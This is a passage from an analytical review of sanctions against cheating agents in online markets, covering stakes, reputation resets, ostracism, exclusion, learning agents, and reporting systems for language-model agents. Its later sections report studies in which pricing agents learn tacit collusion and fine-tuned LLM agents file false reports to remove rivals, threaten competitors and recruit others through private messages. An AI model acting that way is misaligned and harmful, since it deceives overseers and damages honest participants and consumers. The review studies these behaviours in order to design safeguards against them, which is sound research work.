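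The intermediary can certify an identifier without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope, so that the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant can now prove that the identifier is certified, although the intermediary has never seen it. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same for electronic messages.

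An intermediary could still guess who owns an identifier if it appears just after somebody applied, so applicants may need to wait before using theirs. People could also borrow their friends' identities to obtain extra identifiers. A larger arena, where one identifier covers many sites, makes the consequences of bad behaviour harder to escape but lets observers connect more of a person's activities.

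The scheme is harder to apply to software agents because it gives each person one identifier, and one firm may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. A marketplace could issue the identifier to the owner and attach all the owner's agents to it, but would then depend on legal rules that tie agents to owners.

### Why a better reputation can raise the temptation

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player gains the same amount by cheating no matter how good its record is. But a trusted seller usually handles more money than an unknown one, so it has more to steal. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this difference.

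An agent's record in the model has two parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reputation level measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity measures how much evidence supports them. A seller with perfect scores from only three buyers has a high level and a low maturity. Together they determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent, and an increase in either one raises v more when the other is high. In the numerical work, v is the square root of their product, so a level of 0.81 and a maturity of 0.25 give a volume of 0.45.

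In each round the agent either works honestly or commits a one-time deviation, such as keeping its clients' money and delivering nothing. Honest work earns a fee f per unit of volume. The agent also chooses how much effort to put in, which costs money now but improves its later ratings. A deviation yields a share θ of the volume. The enforcer then seizes the agent's stake of s per unit of volume, and the agent pays a fixed cost k to start again. In the main version of the model, it returns with almost no reputation or maturity.

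Gatta and colleagues call the value of deviating minus the value of staying honest the temptation. Calculating it generally requires a computer, because both values depend on everything the agent will do later. When ratings change extremely slowly, however, the condition for honesty reduces to

(f − as)v / (1 − d) > (θ − s)v − k + dV₀.

The left side is the value of earning the fee forever, after subtracting the cost a of locking up each unit of stake. The right side is what the agent can steal, minus the stake and the reset cost, plus the discounted value V₀ of a fresh start.

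In the baseline case, the fee is 6 per cent of the volume v, the agent can steal 70 per cent of v, the reset cost is 0.05, and a new identity starts at 0.01 on both scales. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no stake, honest work is worth 0.6v, while stealing and starting again is worth 0.7v minus about 0.045. The two are equal at a volume of about 0.45, and the agent steals only if its volume is higher than that.

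The amount the agent can steal and its honest income both grow in proportion to its volume, but in this case the amount it can steal grows faster. The reset cost stays the same, so it outweighs the extra gain from stealing for a small agent but is trivial for a large one. A better reputation therefore increases the temptation to steal, even though it also gives the agent more to lose.

Whether the temptation to steal rises or falls with reputation depends on the owner's patience. Without a stake, and with slowly changing ratings, temptation rises with reputation if θ(1 − d) is greater than f and falls if it is smaller. In the baseline case, it falls once the discount factor exceeds about 0.914. At 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v and stealing is not profitable at any level of reputation. Raising the fee from 6 to 7 per cent has the same effect at a discount factor of 0.9, so paying honest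 agents more can replace a penalty.

Gatta and colleagues then solved the full problem by computer, usually on a grid of 300 reputation levels, 300 maturities and 300 levels of effort, and measured the share of records at which an agent gains by deviating. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced that share. They also compared a forced restart with a version in which the agent keeps its identity and suffers only a bad rating. The forced restart generally left fewer records at which the agent gains by deviating, because an agent that keeps its identity also keeps its maturity.

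That comparison seems to favour bans over bad ratings, at least for established agents. But the model fixes in advance whether a violation leads to a ban or a bad rating. A real owner can often choose whether to keep the old identity or start again with a new one, and will pick whichever is worth more.

The simple formula was accurate when each round moved the record 0.1 per cent of the way towards the new evidence. As that rate rose towards 20 per cent, the formula's boundary between honesty and deviation moved away from the computed one, and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. The threshold of 0.45 is therefore a guide to markets where reputations build slowly. It could be far from correct in a young market, where a few reviews can greatly change a seller's reputation.

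### How a stake deters and what it costs

A stake affects both sides of the honesty condition. It reduces what the agent keeps after stealing, but it also makes honest work more expensive because the agent has to lock up capital. In the baseline case with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without a stake steals when the volume exceeds 0.45. If each unit of stake costs 0.03 a round, a stake of 10 per cent of the volume raises that threshold to about 1.5. The largest possible volume is 1, so no agent steals.

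Gatta and colleagues also calculate the stake at which stealing brings no immediate profit over honest work, even for the busiest agent. With the same numbers, this stake is about 61 per cent of the volume. Deterrence from the agent's concern for its future income accounts for the difference between 10 and 61 per cent.

If locking up capital is so expensive that a exceeds 1 − d, a larger stake can make a busy agent more tempted to deviate. In the slow-rating case, however, no agent switches from honesty to theft as the stake rises, and the agents whose temptation increases still prefer honest work by a clear margin. This result assumes that the stake never costs more than the fee brings in. If it did, honest work would lose money and a higher stake might encourage theft, a case that Gatta and colleagues leave to later work.

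Stakes also affect quality. Among agents that never deviate, effort falls as the stake rises, because each additional client brings in less profit, which makes a good rating worth less. Effort also falls as the reputation level rises, but it increases with maturity. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a stake should be no larger than deterrence requires. If the translation seller leaves out a third of a contract, the cause could be deliberate theft or too little effort. A stake forfeited only for theft would make omissions caused by too little effort slightly more likely.

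In the model, an agent loses its stake every time it deviates, so there is no probability of detection. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system for governing economies of autonomous agents, includes one. Its minimum stake is the value at risk divided by the product of the probability of detection and the share of the stake that the enforcer takes, which is the basic deterrence condition rearranged. In practice, it recommends multiplying the result by three, because nobody knows the probability of detection exactly.

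In one of the proposal's high-risk settings, an agent has to lock up about $376,000, usually for hours or days, to take on a mission worth $100,000. The proposal puts the cost of locking up $324,000 at about $89 a day, or roughly 10 per cent a year. That is modest for a short, well-paid mission, but the agent first has to find the capital. *AgentCity* accepts that only operators with cheap or idle capital can sensibly take such work, which is the disadvantage that Shavell found in asset requirements.

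Under the proposal, small agents could pool their stakes. This would help them enter, but it would probably weaken the deterrent, because an agent that cheats would bear only part of the loss and its partners would bear the rest. The pool would have to watch its members closely, much as Shavell's insurers have to observe how careful their policyholders are.

For an agent short of cash, *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time, or holding back the agent's pay until somebody has verified the work. Delayed pay requires no capital at the start. In the translation example, though, the amount held back would have to exceed 120, which may be more than the job is worth. The paper leaves the detailed design for later.

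A stake deters cheating less well when it backs several promises at once. Suppose the seller uses the same 120 as its stake in three marketplaces and cheats in all of them at once, gaining 180. If each catches it with probability 0.5, the chance that none does is 12.5 per cent, so the seller's expected loss is 105. Cheating therefore pays, although the stake would have been about right for one marketplace. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) studies a related danger in blockchain systems that let depositors reuse collateral. Its model distinguishes losses caused by common failures, which depositors cannot avoid by spreading their money, from the extra exposure that reuse creates. An honest owner could therefore lose stakes in several places because of a single fault.

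### Owners and agents that ignore the future

Exclusion, newcomer penalties and reputation all work by threatening future income, so their force depends on the discount factor. An agent without memory or plans effectively has a discount factor of zero, so they can deter only its owner.

Owners do not always care about the future either. Friedman and Resnick avoid this difficulty by making departures random, so that no player knows which round will be its last. An owner who plans to shut an agent down knows which round is the last and can cheat in it without fear of ostracism or a ban. Gatta and colleagues give their agent an endless future, which rules out a planned exit. If the owner of the translation seller intends to close the business on Friday, the owner loses nothing from an 18-round exclusion that starts on Saturday, but can still lose a stake that the marketplace holds until the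 buyers have checked their contracts.

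## Simulations with programmed agents: ostracism and timed exclusion

The economic models treat a ban as a single event that follows detection. Ostracism is more gradual because many agents have to hear of a violation and then avoid the violator, and some may not. Computer scientists have studied this process by programming agents with fixed strategies and having them interact over many rounds. Because the agents can't change their strategies in response to sanctions, the simulations show little about deterrence, but they do show how well ostracism or exclusion contains persistent violators and how much it harms everyone else.

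### Ostracism in a network without a centre

*Friends No More*, by Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, starts from Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central server. A user's program finds a file by sending a request to the few programs it is linked to, which pass it on to their own neighbours. Users can download files without sharing any, and since nobody runs the network, only other users could enforce a norm against this. They can do so because every program depends on its neighbours to pass on its requests.

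The simulated network has 100 agents. An agent looking for a partner, the initiator, picks one of its neighbours at random. It then either deals with that neighbour or asks for a list of that neighbour's neighbours, picks one of those, and continues in the same way. The agents between the initiator and its eventual partner are called mediators.

The two partners play a prisoner's dilemma, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, but with different payoffs. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one of them defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The norm is to cooperate, and there are three types of agent:

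- Meek agents always cooperate. They deal with anyone and give a full list of their neighbours to any agent that asks.
- Violators behave like meek agents except that they always defect.
- Enforcers cooperate too, but they block every agent that has defected against them. A blocked agent can no longer play with the enforcer, and it gets an empty list when it asks for the enforcer's neighbours.

An enforcer also reports each defection to the mediators of that game. Any mediator that is itself an enforcer then blocks the violator as if it were the victim. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues limited this gossip to the mediators to save resources, so an enforcer elsewhere in the network may not learn about the violator until the violator cheats it too.

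The simulations compared two ways of blocking. Suppose an enforcer is between a violator and a meek agent. Under one-way blocking, the violator cannot reach the meek agent through the enforcer, but the enforcer still includes the violator when the meek agent asks for a list of the enforcer's neighbours. The meek agent may then choose the violator as a partner and earn nothing. Under two-way blocking, the enforcer leaves the violator off the list, so neither can find the other through the enforcer.

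Each simulation ran for 1,000 rounds, in which every agent took one turn, and the researchers repeated each combination of settings 50 times. They varied the share of violators from none to half of the population, and the mix of meek agents and enforcers among the rest. They also varied the shape of the network. In a tree, every agent except the one at the top has one parent, as in an organisation chart. In a random network, any two agents may be linked. A small-world network has a regular pattern of links with a few random shortcuts.

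A higher proportion of enforcers reduced the average number of violations that an agent suffered, whatever the share of violators. This average understates the benefit to honest agents, because it includes violations that violators commit against one another. In random and small-world networks with 20 per cent violators, the average rose again when all the other agents were enforcers. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues believe that the violators had found routes to one another and, with no meek agents left to exploit, played among themselves. Each of those games counts as two violations but does the enforcers no harm.

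Before that point, blocking may make things worse for the remaining meek agents. A violator that most enforcers refuse still takes a turn every round and becomes more likely to use it on an agent that refuses nobody. Two-way blocking should reduce this danger. In random and small-world networks, it protected meek agents better than one-way blocking, and its advantage grew with the ratio of enforcers to meek agents.

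In trees, the choice between the two made no clear difference, and violations were lower than in the other networks. A likely reason is that only one route connects any two agents in a tree, so a single enforcer on that route can cut a violator off from everyone on the far side. In the other networks, the violator can often reach them by another route.

The researchers left open whether a violator would have earned more by cooperating, but the payoffs allow a rough estimate. A violator earns 5 from an honest partner and 1 from another violator, so its average falls below the 3 an honest agent earns from another once fewer than half of its games are with honest partners. If it has no partner the rest of the time, the threshold is 60 per cent. The true thresholds are somewhat lower, because honest agents also lose games to violators. Even so, ostracism can make violations unprofitable well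 before it is complete.

An enforcer in this game loses nothing by refusing a violator, since cooperating with one earns 0. In real settings, refusing can leave the enforcer worse off. For example, a buyer who avoids the translation seller may have to pay more elsewhere, and so may prefer to leave the punishing to other buyers.

### How many violations ostracism allows

*A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) proves two limits that hold under any settings, not just those simulated, for agents that follow certain rules.

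Suppose first that every agent refuses to deal with anyone it knows to be a violator. After one violation between two agents, those two never deal with each other again, so the number of violations cannot exceed the number of pairs. With n agents, that is n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for a network of 100. (The paper's own example of a 100-agent forum gives 9,900, which counts every pair twice.)

The researchers then added three more rules: an agent gives a known violator no names, leaves known violators off the lists it gives to others, and tells the mediators whenever somebody cheats it. The first two rules together make up two-way blocking. None of the three lowers the limit when added alone, because a clever violator can get around it by choosing the order of its victims. With only the second rule added, for instance, a violator can cheat distant agents first and its neighbours last.

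When every agent follows all the rules, a violator can commit at most one violation through each of its neighbours, because every route between the violator and the rest of the network passes through a neighbour. After a violation, the victim tells the mediators, including that neighbour, which then closes the route in both directions. The total number of violations therefore cannot exceed twice the number of links, or 1,000 in a network of 100 agents and 500 links. If only ten of those agents are violators, with ten neighbours each, they can commit at most 100 violations, compared with 990 if the other agents merely avoid them.

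Agents with many links can therefore do more damage. When the average agent is linked to more than about half of the others, the simple rule of avoiding violators already guarantees the lower limit, and adding gossip does not reduce that limit further.

These limits assume that violators follow the same rules about blocking and reporting as other agents, which seems unlikely. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues also derived limits that require only the honest agents to follow the rules, provided that these agents are connected to one another. In the same example, ten violators could commit at most 900 violations against honest agents if the honest agents only avoid the violators, and at most about 90 if they follow all the rules.

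The proofs also require a norm that any agent can check. The paper's example is a forum that forbids files above a certain size, certain file types and insults from a fixed list. A mediator can immediately tell whether a message breaks such a rule. Finding that a translated contract lacks a third of its clauses would take much longer.

### When violators learn who the enforcers are

Agents in an open system will not all follow the same rules, so Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran another 552,960 simulations, 20 for each combination of settings. Each simulation had 10 to 200 agents and ran for 10 to 200 rounds. Enforcers made up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the agents, and so did violators. In half of the simulations, violators could avoid agents they had identified as enforcers. A violator identified an enforcer by receiving one of its reports while acting as a mediator.

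The outcome was the violation rate, meaning the share of a violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation. The main differences were as follows:

| Change | Effect on the violation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Enforcers make up 50% of agents instead of 10% | −17.8 |
| Random network instead of a tree | −13.4 |
| Enforcers leave violators off their lists | −7.4 |
| Enforcers give violators no names | −3.1 |
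| Enforcers report violations to mediators | −0.3 |

The number of enforcers mattered most, as in the earlier simulations. But trees, which had been the best networks for enforcement, were now the worst. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues attribute this to the agents near the top of a tree, which mediate a large share of all games and so receive many reports. In the earlier simulations only enforcers could use those reports, but now a violator near the top could use them to find out which agents to avoid.

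The explanation is plausible, but the new simulations also differed in other ways. They were much shorter, violators could search the network systematically for victims, and enforcers never exceeded half of the population, which left plenty of other agents to exploit. The comparison also pools violators that avoid enforcers with those that do not. The simulations therefore show that a tree can perform badly, but not that the violators' use of reports is the whole reason.

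Reporting was almost useless overall, but its effect changed with time. It reduced the violation rate by 1.15 points in simulations with fewer rounds than agents, and increased it by 0.40 points when there were more rounds than agents. Early on, reports helped enforcers recognise violators they had not yet met. Later, most enforcers had revealed themselves by reporting, so violators could bypass them. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest sending reports only to trusted agents or only while a network is new.

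The buyers in the translation marketplace could keep a shared blacklist secret from sellers for the same reason. A seller that knows which buyers check their contracts can deliver complete translations to those buyers and leave out clauses for the rest.

Which network shape to use depends on who controls the network. A designer who runs every agent at the junctions of a tree can use the tree, since no violator can occupy a junction. This is close to having a central platform. Other designers would do better with a random network, which also protects honest agents from being cut off. An agent that is the only connection between two halves of a network can separate them by refusing to pass on names, and a violator in that position may threaten to do so if anyone punishes it.

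### Excluding a member whom the group needs

Members of a file-sharing network lose little by ostracising a violator, because it contributed nothing. In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated a group that depends on all its members. Ninety agents start at the bottom of a pit with 60 levels and must defeat an enemy on each level to climb further. The enemies grow stronger, and the last is about three times as powerful as the first. In each round of a fight, an agent can attack, defend or cower. Cowering restores some health and stamina but leaves the fighting to others.

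A defeated enemy leaves behind swords, shields and potions, but never enough to satisfy everyone. The agents elect a chair, who shares out these items, and they vote on a rule for when agents must attack or defend. If an agent breaks the rule, the chair can exclude it from the shared items for a number of levels, though it remains in the group and can still fight.

Exclusion prevents waste, because a sword is useless to an agent that cowers. But an agent without equipment contributes little to the next fight, even when it is willing to take part. Because the enemies become stronger, an agent that misses several rounds of sharing falls further behind with each level, and the others take more of the damage.

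Blackledge and colleagues compared three ways of setting the length of an exclusion. They used 30 selfless, 30 collective and 30 selfish agents, and measured the average level that the group reached over 30 runs. When every violation brought the same fixed exclusion, groups got furthest when it lasted four levels. Without exclusions, groups did badly because unreliable agents took equipment that they did not use. Groups did about as badly with exclusions of seven levels or more, because too many agents were unarmed at once.

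In those runs, exclusions continued when the group elected a new chair. In other runs, a new chair cancelled its predecessor's exclusions. With this rule, the best length was two levels, and long exclusions did much less harm, since an agent sentenced to seven levels might serve only three. Blackledge and colleagues see an advantage in cancelling exclusions this way, although the benefit came from shortening exclusions that were too long.

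With dynamic exclusions, the chair adjusts the length to the offender's health. An agent is excluded for one extra level if its health is at least one standard deviation above the group's average, and for one level less if its health is at least one standard deviation below. This gives the weakest agents a better chance to re-equip. Adjusting the length helped most when the starting length was too short, partly because the chair could raise a penalty from zero levels to one. Starting lengths above six levels still harmed the group.

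Graduated exclusions grow by one level with each repeat violation, up to a maximum. As Blackledge and colleagues raised the maximum from zero to five levels, the groups climbed higher. Raising it further made no difference, whereas long fixed exclusions had been very harmful.

The size of the harm depends on how much the group needs the offender. A marketplace with hundreds of translation sellers can suspend one with little effect on buyers. If only one seller can translate Icelandic contracts, a long suspension would harm every buyer who needs such a translation.

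### Whether graduated exclusion is best

The graduated scheme comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. She found that long-lasting institutions tend to punish a first offence lightly and repeat offences more severely, and made graduated sanctions one of her design principles. Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated exclusion is the optimal strategy when exclusion is both necessary and harmful, and present their results as evidence for Ostrom's principle.

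Their own comparison supports a weaker claim. They report that all three schemes are equally effective at the best length, so a group that knows the right length is four levels gains nothing from graduation. If a group sets its penalties too short, dynamic exclusion does better than graduated exclusion, which works almost like a fixed penalty when its maximum is one or two levels. Graduated exclusion has the advantage only when the group sets the number of levels too high.

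Even this advantage should be interpreted with care, because the same number means different things in the two schemes. With a fixed length of ten, an agent misses ten levels, a sixth of the whole game, for its first violation. With a graduated maximum of ten, it misses one level for the first violation and two for the next. It would have to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels, ten in all, before it could receive one of five. Blackledge and colleagues infer that no agent in the simulation reached a five-level exclusion. If so, maximums of five and ten have the same effect in practice, which is why the results level off.

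They nevertheless conclude that graduation allows effectively infinite exclusions without harming the group, although the group never imposed long ones. A fairer test would vary the first penalty or the size of each increase, since these determine how long agents are excluded. Graduated penalties that started at seven levels might well harm the group as much as a fixed penalty of seven.

There is still a good practical argument for graduation. Blackledge and colleagues point out that a group facing a disaster cannot run repeated trials to find the best fixed length. A short first penalty limits the damage from a bad guess, and the group can lengthen it for agents that keep offending. Blackledge and colleagues also suggest that the gaps between exclusions give agents time to change their strategy. The level a group reaches cannot confirm this, because agents that return between short exclusions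 also collect more equipment, which would help the group even if they did not change strategy.

Graduated exclusion looks less attractive when owners weigh the gain from cheating against the penalty. In the earlier economic example, an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 gained 60 by leaving out part of a contract. Because the marketplace caught only half of such cases, an exclusion had to cost the owner more than 120, which took 18 rounds. A first exclusion of one round would cost that owner only 10. Unless the owner cared a great deal about longer exclusions later, it would keep cheating until the exclusions had grown considerably longer. Short penalties work better in the survival game because the group needs its members back, but the economic model requires long ones because cheating is still profitable when penalties are short. An enforcer may have to decide which situation it is in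 before choosing a length.

### Lies, mistakes and new names

The agents in *Friends No More* always report violations truthfully, and Blackledge and colleagues explicitly left false gossip out of their game. If false reports were possible, a dishonest agent could use the enforcers to get rid of a competitor. This danger also arises with agents built on language models.

In their later paper, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues proposed a way to check reports. Partners send each other encrypted messages through the mediators, who keep copies that they cannot read. If one partner later complains, it gives the mediators the readable text. They encrypt this text with the recipient's public key and compare the result with their copy. A match proves that the reported message passed through them, so an agent cannot invent a violation. It also cannot convince anyone except the mediators, because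 only they have copies to compare.

The method deals with false accusations but not with victims who keep quiet. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) uses a theoretical model of communities that rely on word of mouth to show why a victim might do so. Instead of telling her next partner that somebody has cheated her, she may prefer to cheat that partner herself. If the community ostracises guilty members permanently, this temptation is so strong that two partners can sustain no more cooperation than they could by punishing each other without the community's help. Ostracism can sustain more cooperation if the community sometimes forgives.

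In an online appendix, Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism is efficient when communication is mechanical, meaning that news is passed on automatically, whatever the messenger stands to gain. The programmed enforcers communicate this way. Their success therefore depends on a kind of honesty that self-interested agents might not show, so it is weak evidence for permanent ostracism among agents that choose what to report. However, Ali and Miller's result is a proof about strategic players, not a simulation of software agents.

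In the ostracism simulations, an agent always knows whether its partner has defected. If enforcers wrongly recorded a defection in one game out of a hundred, an honest agent that played 1,000 games with them would collect about ten false records. The enforcers in *Friends No More* have no rule for unblocking anyone, so honest agents would gradually lose their partners. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues later suggested that enforcers could lift a block after some number of rounds, and wait longer for agents with more known violations. This would combine ostracism with graduated sanctions, but they left it to future work.

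The simulations also keep every agent's identity fixed, and the limits on violations depend on this. A violator with ten neighbours can commit at most ten violations if every other agent follows all the rules. If it can return under a new name with ten new links, it can commit ten more, so the total is unlimited unless the number of returns is limited.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues left new agents outside their model but proposed a precaution that amounts to a newcomer penalty. Existing agents would treat a new link as high risk. They would deal with the newcomer directly so that it could earn trust, but would not give it other agents' names until it had. The newcomer could still cheat each of its ten neighbours once, so the limit would stay the same. But the victims would be the agents that had accepted the links, which would give them a reason to be careful about whom they connect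 to. The researchers also suggested sanctioning agents that accept new links too freely.

Violators returning under new names would weaken graduated exclusion more than fixed exclusion. Each violation under the same name brings a longer exclusion, but a violator that returns as a newcomer starts again with the shortest one. The translation seller's owner could wait out the short suspensions and buy a new account once they became long enough to harm the business.

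## Experiments with learning agents and language-model agents

Learning agents have no fixed reaction to a penalty, unlike the programmed violators in the ostracism simulations. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. A language-model agent's reactions come from its training on text, and nobody can determine them by reading its code. In both cases, researchers have to impose a sanction and observe what the agent does.

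### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues trained groups of agents in two small video-game worlds. In one, the agents eat berries of three colours and can replant any patch in another colour. A colour grows faster the more patches it occupies, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other world, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

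Any agent can zap another at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 game steps and marks it. The mark fades after 50 steps without another zap. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its reward. The sanctions are therefore graduated, and the second combines a fine with a temporary exclusion.

No rule in the program defines a violation. The agents share a public record of every zap and every passed-up opportunity to zap. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent earns a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when the classifier does not. Each agent's colour reflects its most recent work, and grey usually indicates a free rider.

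Groups with this bonus agreed on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups without it, and they collected more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry world and rose in the other, so the improvement must have come from a change in how agents used zaps. In the berry world, the bonus made an agent more likely to be zapped for free riding or for planting a minority colour than for planting the dominant one.

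Some groups settled on a norm of planting blue berries, which none of their members preferred, because agents had happened to plant blue and punish free riders early in training. If the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's reward rose quickly and then collapsed, possibly because punishment had made the bad behaviour so rare that the classifiers stopped classifying it as punishable. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the collapse by freezing the classifiers partway through training. When agents could learn only from zaps they had seen themselves, groups did better than those without the bonus but worse than those with the public record.

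The removed agents later returned, as they would after a suspension from a marketplace. The reported comparisons did not vary the length of the removal or separate its effect from that of the 10-point loss, so they do not show how long a suspension should last.

### A penalty inside the learning rule

The zaps came from other agents, but a designer can also build a penalty into an agent's learning rule. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* on two simulated platforms that each charge buyers and sellers for access. The platforms set prices by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. Without communicating, they often learn to charge more than competing firms would.

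Chica and colleagues measure collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit under full collusion. The level was about 0.3 when users did not care how many others joined their platform. In two settings where users cared a great deal, it exceeded 0.7. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the profit that each platform learned from:

penalty = ρ × (excess of its buyer price over the average + excess of its seller price over the average).

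The excess counts as zero if the platform charges the average or less, and ρ sets the severity. In the two highly collusive settings, the level fell to about 0.3 when ρ was roughly 0.2 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Much higher values of ρ could push the level below zero, meaning the platforms earned less than ordinary competitors would. Idowu and colleagues similarly warn that heavy penalties on coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately.

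The formula does not penalise collusion itself. If one platform charges buyers 12 and the other charges 10, the first pays a penalty on an excess of 1 and the second pays nothing. If both charge 12, neither pays a penalty. The penalty probably works by discouraging either platform from raising its price first. Chica and colleagues tested only two platforms, and the right value of ρ depends on the market, so a regulator could not simply copy the value they used.

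Behaviour that an agent learns with one rival may disappear when it meets another, which is a reason to retest any such penalty with new partners. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers paired trained pricing agents with unfamiliar ones. The agents' profit gain from high prices fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, and further learning recovered only part of the loss.

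### Penalties during training and after it

A penalty during training changes the internal values an agent uses to choose its actions. Habits learned this way can remain after the penalties stop, and an exact copy of the agent will have them too. Because a new account leaves these habits unchanged, the effect of a training penalty survives an identity reset better than a suspension does. But the owner can retrain the agent or leave the penalty out from the start. Chica and colleagues accept that their method works only if regulators enforce it. A regulator would need access to each firm's learning software to do that.

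Suspending an agent once its training has ended does not change its parameters. If the agent runs on a language model, the suspension can affect its later behaviour only through something it reads, such as a notice, a stored memory or new instructions from its owner.

The agents in the berry world were between these two cases. Their peers punished them during the game, but they were still in training and had hundreds of millions of steps to learn from the punishment. A marketplace operator cannot expect the same kind of learning from suspending the translation seller two or three times.

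### Agents that report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied language-model agents after training. Their agents compete for reward and can report one another for breaking norms, in three simulated environments:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each write a post to promote a product. Sixty-four simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent's votes are its reward. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid such things as deceptive claims.
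- In the chatbot competition, 16 to 64 agents are matched in pairs to answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner receives a reward of 1. The norms come from OpenAI's policies for users.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 per round. The norms, from a United Nations code on responsible fishing, require sustainable harvests and honest reporting of catches.

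Half the agents in each population are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. They fine-tuned a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to advertising or fishing. These agents represent systems whose training has unintentionally gone wrong. Their good counterparts were trained on good advice and secure code.

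The second way was to give an ordinary model hostile instructions. One version told it to win at all costs, another hinted that it could misuse reports, and a third explicitly told it to misuse them. The good agents in these runs had friendly instructions.

Removal is the only sanction. Each run lasts 15 rounds, and a removed agent cannot return or earn anything for the rest of the run. The other agents see a list of removed agents but are not told directly who reported them or which reports proved correct.

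### False reports as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt began with a system that removes every agent that anyone reports. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms much more often than the good ones, although they were instructed to follow them. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many reports against compliant agents, so the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

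Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports. Some of them, but none of the good agents, wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor. A few also used private messages to threaten rivals or recruit others to file reports. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern of false reports when they fine-tuned a model from a different developer.

In the fishery, by contrast, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real violators. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the rewards. A marketing agent can gain votes when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when agents that overfish are removed, because overfishing destroys the stock on which its own catch depends. Under the simulation's growth formula, the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, so three agents taking 100 each are enough to deplete it.

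Agents with hostile instructions, even those told only to win at all costs, filed far more false reports in the fishery than the fine-tuned agents did, and within three rounds the system had removed most of the population. In the other two environments, agents with hostile instructions reached the fine-tuned agents' level of false reporting only when their instructions mentioned misusing reports.

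Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents' abuse is strategic, since it depends on what an agent can gain from a false report. The difference between environments supports this, but other results make it less certain. Adding competitors did not noticeably change the rate of false reports, although one might expect a strategic agent to respond to competition. The share of accurate reports also depends on how many violators there are, because even an agent that picks targets at random will report more of them where violations are common.

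The chatbot agents rarely filed reports in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them to think about improving their position on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent deserved a report. Pairing these instructions may also have suggested the abuse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the good agents received the same instructions and filed far fewer false reports.

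### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the first system, which they call Naive, with four others. All of them rely on voluntary reports and punish by removal, but they differ in how they treat the evidence.

Checked sends each report to a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. Checked removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This filters out many false reports, but each one still requires a check, and a false reporter can try again in the next round without penalty.

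Backfire also removes the reporting agent if the verifier rejects its report. In the translation marketplace, a buyer that mistakenly complained about a missing clause would lose its account. An honest mistake therefore brings the same penalty as a deliberate lie, and so does a correct report that the verifier wrongly rejects.

RepVote keeps a reliability score for each reporter, calculated as

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

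where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld and f is the number that it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a poor record needs support from others. After a check, the system updates the reliability of everyone who contributed and resets the suspicion score.

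An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. If it files two true reports for every false one, its reliability stays at 2/3 indefinitely. EscRepVote prevents this by making each rejected report count for more than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. For an agent that has not yet filed a true report, the two systems compare as follows:

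| Rejected reports | RepVote reliability | True reports needed to return to 2/3 | EscRepVote reliability | True reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

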